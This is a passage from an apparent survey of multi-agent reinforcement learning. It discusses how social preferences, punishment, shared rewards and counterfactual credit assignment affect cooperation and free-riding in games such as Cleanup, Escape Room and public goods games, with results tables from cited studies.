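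Each agent uses these estimates in place of the true rewards in an ordinary social preference. Mohamed and colleagues tested inequity aversion and a simpler preference, benevolence, which adds α times the average outcome of the other agents to the agent's own. In ER(5, 3), suppose two agents are already pulling and two are waiting at the door. If the fifth agent also pulls, it loses 1 and the other four gain 5 on average. Counting only that step, pulling is worthwhile for the fifth agent if α is above 0.2.

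They tried two ways of using the estimates. Some agents added the estimates to the reward they learned from. Others kept their own reward and used the estimates only when updating their policies, making an action more likely if the other agents then did better than expected. Some of the agents that used the estimates in the reward also looked ahead, crediting another agent with the reward it could expect from its present position. Without this, an agent that has just spent time cleaning seems to be doing badly, even though apples are about to grow for it.

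The table gives averages over eight runs with five agents. The Cleanup figures are apples per episode.

| Agents' preference | Information about others' rewards | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | not used | −0.3 | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent | true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent | estimates, in policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 |
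| Benevolent | estimates, in reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 |
| Inequity-averse | true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse | estimates and look-ahead, in reward | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents can therefore learn to do work that benefits others without being told how much the others gain. The one complete failure in Escape Room happened because the agents never pulled the lever, so nobody left by the door and they never learned that leaving was worth anything. The look-ahead avoided this problem by giving positions different values before anybody had escaped.

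In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of each other's rewards than with the true rewards. This doesn't mean that hiding rewards helps, because the agents with estimates also had the look-ahead, and without it their total reward was only about half as high. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that agents with true rewards and strong guilt stop eating apples because each apple puts them visibly ahead of whoever is cleaning.

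The look-ahead hurt performance when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window around themselves. Inequity-averse agents without memory then collected no apples. They estimated the others' rewards as accurately as before, but misjudged the value of places they had never seen from that position. Giving the look-ahead to agents that knew the true rewards also ruined their cooperation. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples.

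The method also depends on careful tuning. At every group size from two to twelve, at least one of 16 variants reached the best total in Escape Room, but with five or more agents only two or three did. The main experiments gave every agent the same rewards for the same events, which is the easiest case for judging others by oneself.

### More apples and nothing for the cleaners

Benevolent agents with true rewards produced 1,530 apples in Cleanup, the most of any setting that Mohamed and colleagues chose for high output, but the poorest agent got none. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

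Benevolence allows this because it doesn't depend on who gets the apples. An agent that gives enough weight to the others' rewards has reason to keep cleaning even if it never eats. Specialising may also raise output, since agents don't spend time walking between the river and the orchard. These agents solved the free-riding problem as measured by the group's total reward, but the rewards were divided unequally, since two agents worked while the others ate.

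The inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead shared the apples and the work much more evenly. Each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. They collected 12% fewer apples than the benevolent group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls sharply when any one of them gets very little. The inequity-averse group's Nash welfare was 270, almost the same as its average return. The benevolent group's was 70, although its average return was about 306 apples.

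The price of fairness was higher in other group sizes. The table compares benevolent agents that knew the true rewards with whichever group left its poorest agent best off, among the results that Mohamed and colleagues list for each size:

| Agents | Benevolent, true rewards: total | Its poorest agent | Best for the poorest: total | Its poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010 | 0 | 820 | 216 |
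| 5 | 1,530 | 0 | 1,353 | 252 |
| 7 | 2,609 | 0 | 1,069 | 116 |

With seven agents, the fairer method reduced output by almost three fifths. In the most productive group of seven, two agents got nothing and the other five got between 401 and 568 apples each. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update were a compromise. Together they collected 1,953 apples, and the poorest agent got 34.

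In Escape Room, rewards within an episode cannot be equal, because three agents must lose 1 for two to gain 10. The rules don't require the same three to lose every time, but in Mohamed and colleagues' successful groups they did, and the same two always left by the door.

### Taking turns at the lever

To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger, a running average of what it estimated each agent had earned in past episodes. An agent that had been ahead of the others got less credit for its own gains. With a lead score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it might count an exit as worth 5 instead of 10. The ledger had to take effect only after some agents had begun to succeed, because when it applied from the start, it reduced the credit of the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never formed.

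With the ledger, inequity-averse agents in ER(5, 3) shared the lever in all eight runs, compared with none before. Every agent left by the door in at least a quarter of the episodes, and the worst-off agent's average reward per episode rose from −1 to 1.3. But the group's total reward fell from 17 to 13.1. Groups of other sizes and groups of benevolent agents had similar losses, earning 69% to 80% of the best total.

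The loss came from poor coordination. On the first step of an episode, each of the five agents pulled about 35% of the time, and their choices looked independent of one another. The chance that exactly three pull is then

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18,

and exactly three pulled in 18% of the episodes that Mohamed and colleagues observed. Pulling more often could not have solved this. Even at the best rate, 60%, five independent agents send exactly three to the lever only 35% of the time. The group still kept most of its reward because it had up to five steps in which to get the number right.

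Better information about the past made little difference. Mohamed and colleagues let benevolent agents see how far ahead or behind they were when choosing what to do. In another test, they gave the whole group one accurate ledger. The total stayed near 13.5 in both cases. An average over many episodes can show that an agent has pulled less than its share, but it doesn't determine which three should pull now, especially when all five have similar records.

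A rota would settle which agent pulls in each episode, if all the agents could see something like the episode number. They would also need a reason to follow it. A selfish learner that maximises its reward within one episode gives no weight to exiting in the next, so it still does better by not pulling when its turn comes.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had groups of five people play Cleanup. The players cooperated by taking turns when they could recognise one another and follow how much each had cleaned, but cooperation collapsed when they were anonymous. Learning agents behaved the same way once the researchers gave them a motive to care about reputation, mainly a dislike of having contributed less than the others. Mohamed and colleagues' ledger did not improve results in Cleanup, which they attribute to cleaning being continuous work with no role to pass around. The human groups suggest that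 agents can take turns cleaning, at least within an episode, if each can see who has just done it.

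## The view that cooperation depends on punishment

On this view, cooperation lasts only if the agents that do the work can punish free-riders. A guilty agent that cleans the river in Cleanup also feeds the selfish agents in the orchard. If it could fine them for staying there, cleaning might become the better choice for them too. Supporters add that a designer may not have to teach agents to punish, because an agent that gains when others work has a reason to punish those who don't, and could learn to do so by trial and error.

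The view combines three claims that need separate evidence: that punishment increases cooperation when a designer builds it in, that agents learn to punish when they can choose not to, and that they direct punishment at free-riders. The evidence for the first claim is good. But agents learn to punish mainly when it brings them immediate reward, and they often punish cooperators as well.

### Leaving the punishing to others

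Suppose each of five agents has 1 point and can put it into a common pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally, so a contributed point returns 0.6 to its contributor. Contributing therefore loses an agent 0.4 whatever the others do, although all five end with 3 points if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) adds punishers to a game of this kind. They contribute, and they also pay to fine every defector. Let each fine take 0.3 from the defector and cost the punisher 0.2. With two punishers, two agents that only contribute and one defector, the results are:

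| Agent | Points kept | Share of the pool | Fines and costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each punisher | 0 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Each plain contributor | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Defector | 1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 2.8 |

The defector still has the most points, but it would have more, 3, if it contributed, so the fines give it a reason to change. A single fine of 0.3 would not, because defecting saves 0.4.

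The plain contributors benefit from the fines as much as the punishers do, but each ends up with 0.2 more than a punisher, which is second-order free-riding. If one punisher becomes a plain contributor, the remaining fine is too small to deter defection. Punishment is therefore itself a joint task, which here needs two of the defector's four companions. Once punishment has worked and all five agents contribute, punishers and plain contributors both get 3, so nothing stops the number of punishers from drifting down to one or none.

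One solution is to let a single agent do the punishing. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), an appointed leader sees what everyone contributes and can take points from the other members. Nobody can fine the leader, though, so it can keep its own points. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025), agents punish one another in a game that responds to its current state. This arrangement eases second-order free-riding only partly, and only under certain conditions.

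*Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents an evolutionary model in which outsiders do the punishing. Each outsider oversees one player and decides in advance whether to fine it for defecting. Outsiders also receive a payoff from their surroundings, which can depend on whether they are punishers and whether the player cooperates. From any mixed start, punishment and cooperation both take over completely if this payoff is higher for punishers than for non-punishers, whether players cooperate or defect, and the difference when players defect exceeds the cost of imposing a fine. If punishers get nothing extra, their numbers fall for as long as any defectors remain. The population can also cycle if punishers do better than non-punishers only while defection is common, because punishers then decline as cooperation spreads,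 and defectors return.

### Why learners miss the benefit

In the five-agent example, punishing a defector can raise the punisher's total reward. The punisher loses 0.2, but if the defector starts to contribute, the punisher gets 0.6 more in every later round. An independent learner will rarely connect the punishment with the later gain, because the loss is immediate and the defector may change its behaviour only many episodes later. Ordinary learners undervalued voluntary transfers of reward in Escape Room for the same reason.

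By the time the benefit arrives, there may also be nobody left to punish, so the learning rule credits the higher reward to whatever the agent is doing then instead of to the earlier punishment. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) describe the general difficulty in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. An agent can't value an action correctly until the action's consequences appear in its own record of play, and many of those consequences are effects on what other agents learn.

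Exploration is unlikely to help. If one agent tries punishing while the others don't, it loses 0.2 reward and the defector still does better by defecting. Two agents would have to keep punishing at the same time, long enough to change the defector's policy, before either could observe any effect.

A learner can discover punishment much more easily if it brings an immediate reward, for instance if the punisher keeps the fine.

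### Direct and third-party punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested both cases in groups of five independent learners. Each agent was paired with another for an episode of ten rounds. In every round, the pair played a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under direct punishment, the two players then decided whether to punish each other. Under third-party punishment, two randomly chosen agents from outside the pair each decided whether to punish one of the players. Some groups used both kinds.

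In half of the experiments, agents also chose their partners, and a chosen agent could not refuse. They based the choice on public reputations, which rose by 1 when an agent cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected. Punishing also changed the punisher's reputation. Each agent had separate neural networks for playing, punishing and, where needed, choosing a partner.

A punisher always paid 10, and its target always lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got some reward back. This was 7 in one version and 12 in the other, which gives these net effects:

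| Target | Punisher, 7 back | Punisher, 12 back | Target's reward | Punisher's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | −3 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Cooperator | −10 | −10 | −3 | −3 |

When agents lost 3 by punishing a defector, no group learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection. This happened even with reputation, where punishing one defector improved an agent's reputation as much as cooperating twice. When agents gained 2 by punishing a defector, every combination of mechanisms led to cooperation.

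This is strong evidence that punishment can support cooperation, and fairly strong evidence that learners don't learn to punish when doing so lowers their own reward. The agents that did punish were rewarded for it. The environment identified defectors and gave this reward only for punishing them, so the agents could also learn from it whom to punish.

### The most cooperation and the least reward

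Among the groups in which agents were rewarded for punishing defectors, those with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most and reached that level soonest, but they also ended with the lowest total reward. Groups with direct punishment and a choice of partners had the highest total reward, although they cooperated slightly less than groups with third-party punishment.

| Punishment | Cooperation at the end | Total reward at the end | Punishment of cooperators |
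|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | high, but the lowest of the three | highest | common early, then disappears |
| Third-party | higher | lower | continues |
| Both | highest | lowest | continues, with twice the opportunities |

The payoffs explain much of this. Punishing a defector changes the group's total by +2 − 3 = −1, while punishing a cooperator changes it by −10 − 3 = −13. A group can therefore gain more by targeting punishment more accurately than by turning its last few defectors into cooperators.

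For about the first 185 episodes, groups with direct punishment aimed the smallest share of their punishments at defectors, and agents had little reason to cooperate when they might be punished for it. But there were so many defectors that agents had plenty of chances to learn that punishing them was worthwhile. Cooperation rose sharply at about episode 350. By then the agents had stopped punishing cooperators, so they punished less and less as defectors became scarce. This left them with more reward but also reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors, and about 10% of the agents continued to defect.

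Third-party punishers punished defectors more reliably at first, so cooperation came sooner. But they never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread before the agents had met enough defectors to learn whom to punish. Random exploration doesn't explain the difference, since the punishment networks in all the groups explored at the same rate.

Choosing partners helped the groups with direct punishment. Agents learned to pick cooperators almost every time, and came to prefer those that punished only defectors. When agents in these groups could not choose partners, cooperation rose and fell slightly towards the end of training, much like the cycles that Wang and colleagues describe. In groups with third-party punishment, choosing partners slightly slowed the spread of cooperation.

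Giving agents more information about the past sometimes made things worse. Defection took over when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish, but they did better when they saw only what the two players had just done. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

### Fines that go to the punisher

Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, removed second-order free-riding by giving the fine to the punisher. At each step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate and which action to penalise (cooperation, defection or neither). It is then matched with a random partner. If the partner has taken the penalised action, the agent receives the fine from the partner; otherwise, the agent loses nothing.

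The agents were independent Q-learners in a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 players. An agent that contributed gave up 1 unit of reward and got back only 2/N from its own contribution, where N is the number of players. In a group of 64, that is about 0.03. Cooperation was low and unstable without fines, but more than 90% of the agents cooperated when the fines were large enough. The fines were much larger than the contribution, reaching 300 in the group of 128.

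In the first few hundred steps, a growing number of agents defected while penalising others for defecting. Most of the group began to cooperate only after this. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 ended up cooperating and penalising defection, about ten cooperated while penalising cooperation, and about four defected while penalising cooperation.

The agents that penalised cooperators had chosen the more profitable target. With 60 cooperators and four defectors, a cooperator that penalises defection collects an average of about 10 per step, because it rarely meets a defector, whereas one that penalises cooperation collects about 150. The large majority that penalised defection would therefore have gained by switching. Cooperation may have lasted partly because agents explored less over time and had almost stopped exploring by the end. Schmid and colleagues suggest this explanation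 for their two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation lasted although their analysis found no stable equilibrium.

The study therefore shows that agents readily learn to punish when they keep the fine, but also that it gives them a reason to take reward from any agent that has some. Dasgupta and Musolesi avoided this by rewarding only agents that punished defectors, which requires an environment that can detect defection.

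### Refusing to play with defectors

Agents can also punish a defector by choosing another partner, which doesn't lower the chooser's own payoff and usually raises it. Anastassacos and colleagues gave selfish Q-learners this choice before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Every agent could see what each of the others had done in its last game. As in the later study by Dasgupta and Musolesi, a chosen agent could not refuse.

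With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With a choice of partners, they went through four phases:

1. Almost all the agents defected, because they had not yet learned to choose partners well.
2. From about episode 2,500, they chose partners that had cooperated and exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more and more agents defected against partners that had defected and cooperated with the rest. This strategy is called tit-for-tat.
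4. By about episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-tat includes a second kind of punishment, defecting against a defector. Unlike the fines, which no agent learned to impose, this immediately benefits the punisher, which gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating. But other agents are less likely to choose the punisher in the next round, because they see only that it has just defected.

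Agents that always cooperated did not have this disadvantage. They were chosen more often and earned the most in the third phase, while the tit-for-tat agents restrained the defectors. This is second-order free-riding among learners, but it didn't destroy cooperation. Most agents still used tit-for-tat at the end, even though it did not always earn the highest reward.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dasgupta and Musolesi, whose agents could choose partners but still ended up defecting when punishing others reduced their own reward. The studies differ in several ways, including how agents judge one another and how long each partnership lasts. Training time may also matter. Dasgupta and Musolesi stopped after 2,000 episodes, when their results had settled, but the agents of Anastassacos and colleagues were still mostly defecting at that point. The two studies used different kinds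 of episodes, though, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

Partner choice works best in two-player games. In the orchard, a guard cannot keep a free-rider from the apples by refusing to stand beside it, so the agents would need some other way to exclude free-riders.

### Learning what the group punishes

In larger worlds, agents may have to work out what counts as free-riding. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents to infer this from one another's behaviour. Whenever one agent had another in range of its punishment beam, all the agents received a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent then received a small extra reward for firing when its classifier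 predicted punishment, and a penalty for firing when it didn't.

The agents therefore had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished, but the researchers did not specify what that should be. They tested the agents in two games that each combined a coordination problem with a temptation to free-ride. In Allelopathic Harvest, each colour of berry grows faster the more of that colour the agents plant, so they do best by settling on one colour. They also have to plant berries instead of just eating them. The other game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. Agents changed colour according to their latest work and turned grey after eating, which made free-riders easy to recognise.

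Groups with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they collected more reward, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the improvement must have come from how they used the beam.

The norms could still be bad. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue. If early exploration happened to favour blue, the agents learned to punish departures from it.

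Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after a set period. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a test, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that agents still fired at random after free-riding had become rare, so most of the agents they hit were cooperators. The classifiers would then have learned that the group punishes cooperation.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

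The method in Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, does without an extra reward for punishing. Each agent first trains a defection predictor, a network that learns which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. The predictor gives every possible action a probability, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is above an equal share, which would be 25% if there were four actions. The severity of the punishment is then

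(probability of the action taken) ÷ (highest probability of any action).

The target loses this fraction of the full fine, and the punisher pays the same fraction of the full cost. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, the severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

The agent does not punish every defection. It divides time into periods and counts how often the other agent defects in each. Punishment has failed in a period if defection remains noticeable and has not fallen from the period before, or is still close to its earlier average. The probability of punishing is

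1 − (share of past periods in which punishment failed).

An agent whose punishments have failed in three of four periods therefore punishes only a quarter of further defections. This limits how much reward it loses by punishing partners that never respond.

Tang, Kong and colleagues tested the method in four grid games. The table shows the group's total reward, without fines or costs, for agents with a trained predictor and for agents with a random, untrained one.

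| Game | Agents | The temptation | Full fine | Trained predictor | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | take the partner's coin for 1, which loses the partner 2 | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | let another agent pay 4 to clear snow, which gives everyone 6 | 2.1 | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | hunt hare for 1 instead of a stag for a shared 10 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
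| Foraging | 12 | eat berries worth 4, which cuts the value of other agents' berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 439.3 | 60.6 |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much cooperation depends on directing punishment at defectors. Both groups punished, but only those that could recognise defection cooperated well. Adjusting the probability made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It did matter against a partner programmed always to defect, because agents without the adjustment kept giving up reward to punish it without effect.

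The method also did better than several alternatives. Ordinary independent learners had an action for punishing but did not learn to use it effectively, and they hunted hares in the Stag Hunt. Agents that mixed their rewards with one another's learned to cooperate in the Coin Game and Snowdrift, but more slowly, and they did badly in Foraging. The classifier method of Vinitsky and colleagues failed in the Coin Game, where both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the extra reward.

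The agents learned which actions harmed them and how to behave under the threat of fines, but they did not learn to punish. The designers fixed the rules for when and how severely to punish, and no agent could decide to leave punishing to others. The designers also set the fines high enough to cancel the gains from defecting. In the Stag Hunt, for example, full fines from all three companions add up to 1.2, which is more than a hare is worth.

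Tang, Kong and colleagues also prove that their agents reach full cooperation in a five-agent public goods game with the same payoffs as the earlier example. An agent loses 0.4 by contributing, so four fines make contributing worthwhile if each is above 0.1. In experiments, fines of 0.2 were enough only when punishers lost little by punishing, and fines of 0.3 were enough at every size of loss tested. The proof assumes that all four companions punish, so second-order free-riding cannot arise. The results are good evidence that well-aimed punishment works, but they don't show that selfish agents would choose to provide it.

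### Punishing when only some should work

Punishment is simplest when every agent should do the same thing, such as hunt stag. It can waste effort when a task needs only some of them. In the orchard that needs three guards, fines could force all five agents to stand guard. This would be fairer, but the two extra guards would add nothing, and the average reward would be 9, compared with 9.4 for three guards and two free-riders.

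In Escape Room, the same policy would be much worse. If every agent that wasn't pulling the lever were fined more than 11, all five would pull it and nobody would leave by the door. The group would lose 5 instead of gaining 17. For punishment to be useful, the agents must first agree on which three should pull, and fining those who don't pull doesn't determine which three that should be.

A predictor like that of Tang, Kong and colleagues could avoid some of this waste, because it takes the other agents' actions into account. It could learn that an idle agent does harm when nobody is clearing the snow but not when another agent already is.

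### Punishment as aggression

The main objection to this view is that agents use punishment to get rid of rivals, as they did with the beam in Gathering. Giving agents a weapon may therefore make the group worse off.

The evidence supports much of this reply. Ordinary learners in the berry game of Vinitsky and colleagues fired about as often as those that followed norms, although they cooperated less. Some of the agents trained by Schmid and colleagues made a steady income from fining cooperators. Even the defection predictor detects harm to the punisher's own reward, which is not the same as free-riding. In a game where agents only compete for apples, it could classify a peaceful rival's eating as defection.

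Agents may also punish cooperators to make them less attractive as partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi mention this possibility, but their experiment could not reveal it because punishment did not change the target's reputation. How often their agents punished cooperators by mistake is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would punish them if they gained by it.

Competing for food can also have the same effect as enforcement. In Cleanup, an agent that fires at its rivals in the orchard will mostly hit agents that aren't cleaning, which may make cleaning more attractive even if the agent has no motive to enforce it. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that their classifiers may at first have learned a rule as simple as firing at anyone who might take a nearby berry. The agents' built-in motive to follow the group could then turn this selfish habit into a norm. One could separate the two motives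 by placing a free-rider within range when there is no food to compete for, since an agent that only wants food would then have no reason to fire.

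## Whether a shared reward removes free-riding or causes it

Fines, payments and guilt all make agents with separate rewards take account of one another. A designer can do this more directly by giving every agent the group's total reward. In the orchard that needs three guards, a pivotal guard would then weigh the group's 50 points from the apples, instead of its own 10, against the 1 point that guarding takes away. Guarding becomes worthwhile when the chance of being pivotal is above 0.02, down from 0.1. The tipping point falls from 0.15 to 0.06, and the stable level of participation rises from 0.85 to 0.94, the best level for the group. If the task needs all five guards, the tipping point falls from 0.56 to 0.38. An agent also gains nothing by leaving the work to another, because the other's effort lowers its reward as much as its own effort would.

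The objection to a shared reward is that agents receive it even if they do nothing, and it doesn't show which of them earned it. In several experiments, agents given a shared reward did become idle. But an agent can become idle for two different reasons.

Agents that share a reward may idle for two reasons. The first is that the reward rule penalizes each agent for its own effort. If agents share the food but each loses reward when it moves, an agent may get more by standing still, so idling is rational. The second is weak credit assignment, which is a failure to learn which actions, by which agents, produced a reward. An agent that can't tell whether its own actions made a difference may learn to idle even though it would get more by working. One way to tell the two causes apart is to remove the penalty for effort. If agents still idle, they have made a learning error.

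### Predators that share the kill

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing is Not Needed*, trained groups of predators to chase a single prey around two obstacles. A predator bit the prey by colliding with it, and one bite in five killed it. Only a kill brought a reward, a fixed amount that the predators divided according to their distance from the prey. Predator i's share was proportional to

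(dᵢ + 1 − k)⁻ˢ,

where dᵢ is its distance from the prey at the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is the "selfish index". Suppose the killer is at distance k and a second predator is one unit further away. With s = 0 they get half each. With s = 2 the killer gets four fifths, and with a very large s it gets everything.

Each predator also lost reward in proportion to the force it used to move. Under equal shares, the predators therefore split the reward but each took the full penalty for its own movement, which is the first of the two causes of idleness.

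| Change in the hunt | Killer takes all | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| More predators | kills rise steadily | kills stay level or fall |
| Costlier movement | fewer kills, but hunting continues at the highest cost tested | no kills once the cost ratio reaches 0.01 |
| Faster prey | fewer kills, but still the most of any rule | fewer kills |

Even a small penalty for effort made predators that shared rewards equally almost stop moving. The incentives explain this. If one of six predators works harder and the group makes one more kill, that predator gets a sixth of the reward but takes the full penalty for its extra effort. Its share shrinks as the group grows. When only the killer is rewarded, a predator gets the whole reward for an extra kill, and it also gains by making a kill that another predator would have made.

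Zhao and colleagues also took predators that had trained for 60,000 episodes on individual rewards and trained them for another 60,000 on equal shares of the reward. The predators then made significantly fewer kills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that coordinated hunting is not an equilibrium when predators share the reward, possibly because of free-riding.

However, kills declined whether or not predators were penalized for moving. With no penalty and equal shares, a predator can gain only if the group makes more kills, so it has no incentive to stop helping. The decline in that condition looks more like a learning error than free-riding.

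The experiment is also weak evidence about tasks that strictly require several agents, because one predator could make the kill. The others helped by blocking the prey's escape but weren't essential. If a kill needed two predators, a rule that rewarded only the closest would give the other just the penalty for moving, so it would do better to stay away. Wolfpack avoided this problem by rewarding every wolf near the prey. Some sharing may therefore be necessary when a task needs several agents, even though it was unnecessary in this experiment.

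### How an agent becomes lazy

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* for a failure that can occur even when effort carries no penalty. They first trained a single learner to choose the actions of two agents. Often one agent learned something useful and the other did almost nothing. Once the first agent was doing well, the second agent's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team's reward, so the learner came to avoid that exploration.

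In their football example, one player has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse for the team, so that player learns not to shoot, gets no practice and stays weak.

Independent learners that share a team reward have a related problem, which Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. An agent that sees only its surroundings may get a reward for something a teammate did out of sight, and may then attribute that reward to whatever it was doing at the time.

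Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, tested independent learners in games where free-riding can easily happen. In one, four predators hunt two prey, and at least two predators must catch a prey at the same time. All four predators then get a reward of 5 each. Every agent also loses 0.01 per step, even if it stands still.

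The proposed remedy lets an agent learn from a reward only if the agent could have helped to cause it. In the predator-prey hunt, a predator counts the reward for a catch only if it could see prey just before the catch. Agents that followed this rule did slightly better than ordinary independent learners in the hunt, and much better in a game where agents have to cut down trees together.

The difference was clearest in a battle from the video game StarCraft, which Pina and colleagues altered to make rewards rarer. Only two of the five ordinary learners shot at the enemy, while the other three wandered around. When a trained model determined which agents received credit, all five took part. The model matched the researchers' own rule 87% of the time in the ordinary version of this battle. Most of its errors gave credit to agents that hadn't earned it, which is no worse than what a plain team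 reward does.

Under a rule based on what an agent can see, a predator that watches a catch without helping still gets credit, while one that drives the prey towards its teammates and then loses sight of it gets none.

### Separating one agent's contribution from another's

A small example shows why credit is hard to assign. Suppose two agents are in separate orchards and both receive the combined reward. Agent 1 can gather, which adds 10, or wander, which adds nothing. While exploring, it does each half the time. Agent 2 can work, which adds 1, or idle, which adds nothing. Working carries no penalty, so agent 2 should always work.

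| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward | Difference reward for agent 2 | Advantage for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gathers | works | 11 | 1 | +0.5 |
| gathers | idles | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| wanders | works | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| wanders | idles | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose agent 2 first works while agent 1 is wandering, and later idles while agent 1 is gathering. It gets a reward of 1 for working and 10 for idling, so idling looks much better. Enough experience would correct this, but agent 2 needs about 200 trials of each action before the true difference of 1 is twice the standard error. With nine partners like agent 1, it would need about 1,800 trials of each.

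A difference reward removes this noise. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. In the example, agent 2 gets 1 for working, whatever agent 1 does, so it needs to try each action only once. But calculating what the team would have received without an agent usually requires extra simulations and a default action to represent the agent's absence.

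Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) avoid both requirements in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, which introduced a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic estimates Q(s, u), the team's return when the agents take the joint action u in state s. COMA then compares the action that agent i took with the average over the actions it might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed:

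Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′)).

Here πᵢ(u′) is the probability that agent i takes action u′, and u₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. If agent 2 works half the time and agent 1 is gathering, the average is 10.5, so working has an advantage of 0.5 and idling has one of −0.5. These values don't depend on what agent 1 does, as the last column of the table shows. In StarCraft battles, COMA did better on average than the other methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tested. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard example of counterfactual credit.

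Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was value decomposition (VDN), which adds the agents' separate value estimates and trains them together until the sum matches the team's return. In the example, agent 1's estimates can become 10 and 0, and agent 2's can become 1 and 0. In two-player maze tasks, VDN worked much better than independent learning or a single learner for both agents.

An additive split fits less well when agents need each other. Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 10 if both agents pull their levers and nothing otherwise. If all four combinations of actions are equally common, the best additive fit gives 7.5 when both pull, 2.5 when one pulls and −2.5 when neither does. All four values are wrong, although pulling still gets a higher value than not pulling. In the SocialJax version of Cleanup, VDN agents cleaned about 14 water tiles, while independent learners on a fully shared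 reward cleaned 110. Guo and colleagues attribute VDN's poor results in the harder games to the additive split.

Counterfactual credit also has a limit, because it doesn't help agents discover joint action. A difference reward gives each agent the change in team reward that its own action causes. In the orchard that needs three guards, each of the three would get 49, while a fourth would get −1 because it adds only the penalty for guarding. This correctly discourages the fourth guard, but it also discourages a guard standing alone, which gets −1 as well.

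### How much reward to exchange

Between individual and team rewards lies a range of partial sharing. Guo and colleagues tested this range in SocialJax with a rule called reward exchange. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so it learns from

s × (its own reward) + (1 − s) ÷ (n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

The amount of sharing can be measured by how much another agent's reward counts relative to an agent's own. This ratio is 0 for individual rewards and 1 for a fully shared reward. In Coop Mining, which has six agents, a ratio of 0.25 means that each agent keeps about 44% of its reward and gives about 11% to each of the others.

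The table shows the smallest ratio that reached at least 95% of the best return in each game.

| Game | Return with individual rewards | Smallest sufficient ratio | Return at that ratio | Return with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 0.25 | 727 | 726 |
| Coins | 39 | 0.5 | 162 | 164 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 0.5 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 0.5 | 260 | 227 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0.5 | 1,780 | 970 |
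| Harvest, two closed rooms | 71 | 0.75 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest, open | 67 | 1 | 420 | 420 |
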